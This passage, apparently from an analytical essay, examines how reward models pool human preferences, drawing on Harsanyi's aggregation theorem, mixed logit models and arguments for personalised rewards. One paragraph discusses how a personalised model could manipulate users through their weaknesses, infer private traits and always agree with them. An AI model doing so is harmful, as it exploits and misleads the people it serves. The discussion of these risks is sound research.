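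For much of the twentieth century, economists pooled households because they had only national totals. Reward model developers collect judgements from individuals and can keep those records, so pooling is more often a choice. The records may still be sparse if each person makes only a few comparisons.

The largest difference is that, after the reward model is fitted, a language model can still give a short answer to one person and a long answer to another, whereas a country usually has one tax law and everyone in a market faces much the same prices.

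### Is a preference that nobody holds a defect?

Kirman and others criticise the representative agent partly because its preferences may belong to nobody, but the same is true of most compromises. If one resident wants a two-hectare park and another wants a six-hectare one, a four-hectare park may be fair even though neither asked for it. A reward that mildly favours short answers, fitted to people with strong views on both sides, could be fair in the same way.

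John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 gives this defence a precise form. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, sets out its assumptions. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, and so does an impartial observer who ranks them for society. If everyone is indifferent between two options, the observer is too. The observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant:

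u = Σ_i a_i u_i + b

This follows from the same fact about straight lines. Because the observer is indifferent whenever everyone else is, the observer's utility depends only on the list of individual utilities. A coin toss between two options gives everyone, including the observer, the average of their utilities for the two options. The observer's utility must therefore preserve averages, which makes it a straight-line function of the individual utilities. Unless one person has all the weight, the observer's preferences may match nobody's.

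The theorem is a good answer to the complaint that the fitted agent doesn't exist, but it doesn't justify the standard pooled reward. For the chatbot, the sum of utilities is higher for the longer answer, while the fitted reward is higher for the shorter one. A restricted reward can also violate the weakest requirement of fairness, that if everyone prefers one option to another, it should rank higher.

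The pooled reward also violates a condition that Mongin uses to strengthen the theorem, which is that the ranking of two options should depend only on people's utilities for those two. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the larger group could put A ahead of B in the pooled ranking just by changing where it ranked C.

Averaging utilities also differs from choosing the middle option. Suppose half of a chatbot's users value short, medium and long answers at 1, 0.3 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 0.3 and 1. Average utility is 0.5 for short and long answers but only 0.3 for medium ones, so a developer who chose medium answers as a compromise would get the lowest average utility of the three. If people always choose the answer they like better, each length wins half its comparisons, and the pooled reward gives all three the same score.

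Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's original theorem takes one set of individual utilities as given, so the weights in Harsanyi's sum might change whenever someone's preferences did. Mongin answered this by proving a version that covers all possible sets of utilities and gives fixed weights. Equal weights require the further assumption that the observer treats everyone alike.

Comparing one person's utility with another's is harder. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by ten doesn't change how they rank gambles, but it changes the sum of everyone's utilities. For the chatbot, if we rescaled utilities so that the choice of answer mattered equally to everyone, the average value of the shorter answer would be 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 instead of −0.2. Mongin agrees with earlier critics that the theorem assumes such comparisons are possible, and calls it "an effective argument, although by no means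 a decisive one".

Aouad and colleagues use Harsanyi's theorem to defend average utility as a target for reward models, but they acknowledge that the theorem concerns gambles, while annotators compare definite responses. The theorem also doesn't justify measuring strength of preference by how consistently annotators choose one response over another, as the Bradley–Terry formula does.

Some people would also object to summing utilities even if everyone's utilities were comparable. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one response is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but someone who cares about equality would prefer the first.

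Developers who fit a reward model to many people may get a compromise they didn't intend, with weights that depend on who labelled the most and which pairs they saw. Sometimes people don't need a compromise at all. The unintended compromise is a stronger criticism than the fact that nobody holds the fitted preferences, which is a weak criticism by itself.

### The case for personal rewards

Gârbacea argues that developers should learn what each user prefers instead of what an average user would. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like caveats, a model trained on the pooled preferences will tend to give direct answers and serve the 40% badly. Someone in the minority on tone, length and level of detail gets answers that suit them poorly on all three. Gârbacea reports that personalised models did 15–30% better on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks.

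Gârbacea also discusses the drawbacks of personalization at length. A model that knows a user's values and weaknesses could use them to manipulate that user. It could infer private facts, such as political views or health problems, from seemingly harmless preferences. If it always agrees with people, they may have fewer reasons to change their minds and fewer facts in common with others. Auditors would find it harder to check a system that behaves differently for every user.

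The proposed solution is bounded personalisation. Models would adapt freely to preferences about style, tone, format and expertise. On sensitive or value-laden topics, they would adapt only with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the model has inferred about them. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protections for other people would be the same for everyone.

This is a reasonable division, and it answers much of the worry about auditing. Gârbacea's reply on manipulation is less convincing. Gârbacea argues that forcing everyone to use a model built for the majority is also manipulation, because it makes people more alike. That may be a real harm, but detailed profiles of each user make targeted manipulation easier, and a pooled model doesn't need them.

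Gârbacea also claims that personalisation helps users with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. This is plausible for preferences about answer length if the model has learned each user's taste correctly, but it may not have done so from only a few comparisons per person. In Aouad and colleagues' experiment, dividing annotators into more groups eventually made the estimate of the average worse, and a separate reward for each user would divide the data much further. The gains on LaMP don't show that nobody is worse off, because they don't account for harm to privacy or public debate.

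Personal rewards also can't replace pooling entirely. People disagree about which answers are harmful and which topics need safeguards, so somebody has to set one boundary for all users. Gârbacea suggests setting it through open deliberation that people can challenge. That may well be better than fitting a reward to whatever labels are available, but it still combines conflicting views into one rule.

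### Estimating a population instead of one person

Economists who study individual choices often use a mixed logit model, also called a random-coefficients logit. It assumes that each person has their own weights θ on the features of the options, and it estimates how these weights are distributed in the population. Suppose x_t is the difference in features between the option a person chose in comparison t and the one they rejected. The probability of all that person's choices is

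∫ Π_t σ(x_t · θ) f(θ) dθ

where f is the distribution of weights. The product is inside the integral because the same weights apply to all of one person's choices. If everyone has the same θ, the formula reduces to the standard pooled model. Repeated observations of the same people, which economists call panel data, help to separate lasting differences from inconsistency.

*MixDPO* (2026) applies this idea to training language models on preferences. It cites a theorem by Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train that a mixed logit can approximate almost any model in which people choose the option with the highest utility, where utility includes a random part. But *MixDPO* lets only the strength of preferences vary. If the strength is always positive, people differ in how reliably they choose the better response but not in which response they consider better, so the method would miss the disagreement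 among the chatbot's users.

A flexible model also doesn't make up for missing data. Economists often assume that the weights follow a bell curve, which is symmetric. Suppose each chatbot user compares the same two answers twice. A bell curve with a mean of about +0.17 and a standard deviation of about 2 reproduces both the win rate of 52.6% and the 70% of users who choose the same answer both times. But the true mean is −0.2, so the model gets the sign of the mean wrong despite fitting the data perfectly. A developer who knew that there were exactly two types of user could find the right answer from three independent choices per person, because the only unknowns would be the size of one group and the preference of each group. Without that knowledge, the method described earlier needed eight choices per person.

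Estimating a reward for each person and then averaging the results can also fail. Aiyer and Shao analyse the case where nobody's utilities for two options differ by more than 1. If a developer limits each estimate to that range, someone whose true difference is 1 can get an estimate that is too low but never one that is too high. Recruiting more people doesn't remove this bias. To detect a gap half as large between two options, the developer needs about four times as many answers from each person. Aiyer and Shao avoid this by scoring each person's record differently. With three answers per person, for example, a 3–0 record counts as 1 + ½ + ⅓, or about 1.83, and a 2–1 record counts as 0.5. The average of these scores approaches the true average much faster as each person gives more answers.

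Liu and colleagues connect disagreement among annotators to hierarchical models, which statisticians use when they have a little data on each of many people. These models estimate the population and the individuals together. Someone who has made three comparisons gets an estimate close to the population's average, while someone who has made 300 gets one based mostly on their own choices. This makes dividing the data less of a problem, although people with unusual tastes will look more ordinary than they are until they have made enough comparisons.

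*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) investigates whether a single model can infer a new person's reward from a few examples of their choices. If so, developers would not need to train a separate model for each user. They would still need to decide how much weight to give each person when setting rules that must be the same for everyone.

Mixtures of rewards fitted to pooled win rates don't necessarily describe real groups, and Wang and colleagues point out that their weighted characters have the same limitation. A character can have a weight of 20% without a fifth of the population thinking that way. This matters if a developer wants to know how many people a new model would make worse off, but not if the developer only wants to predict win rates.
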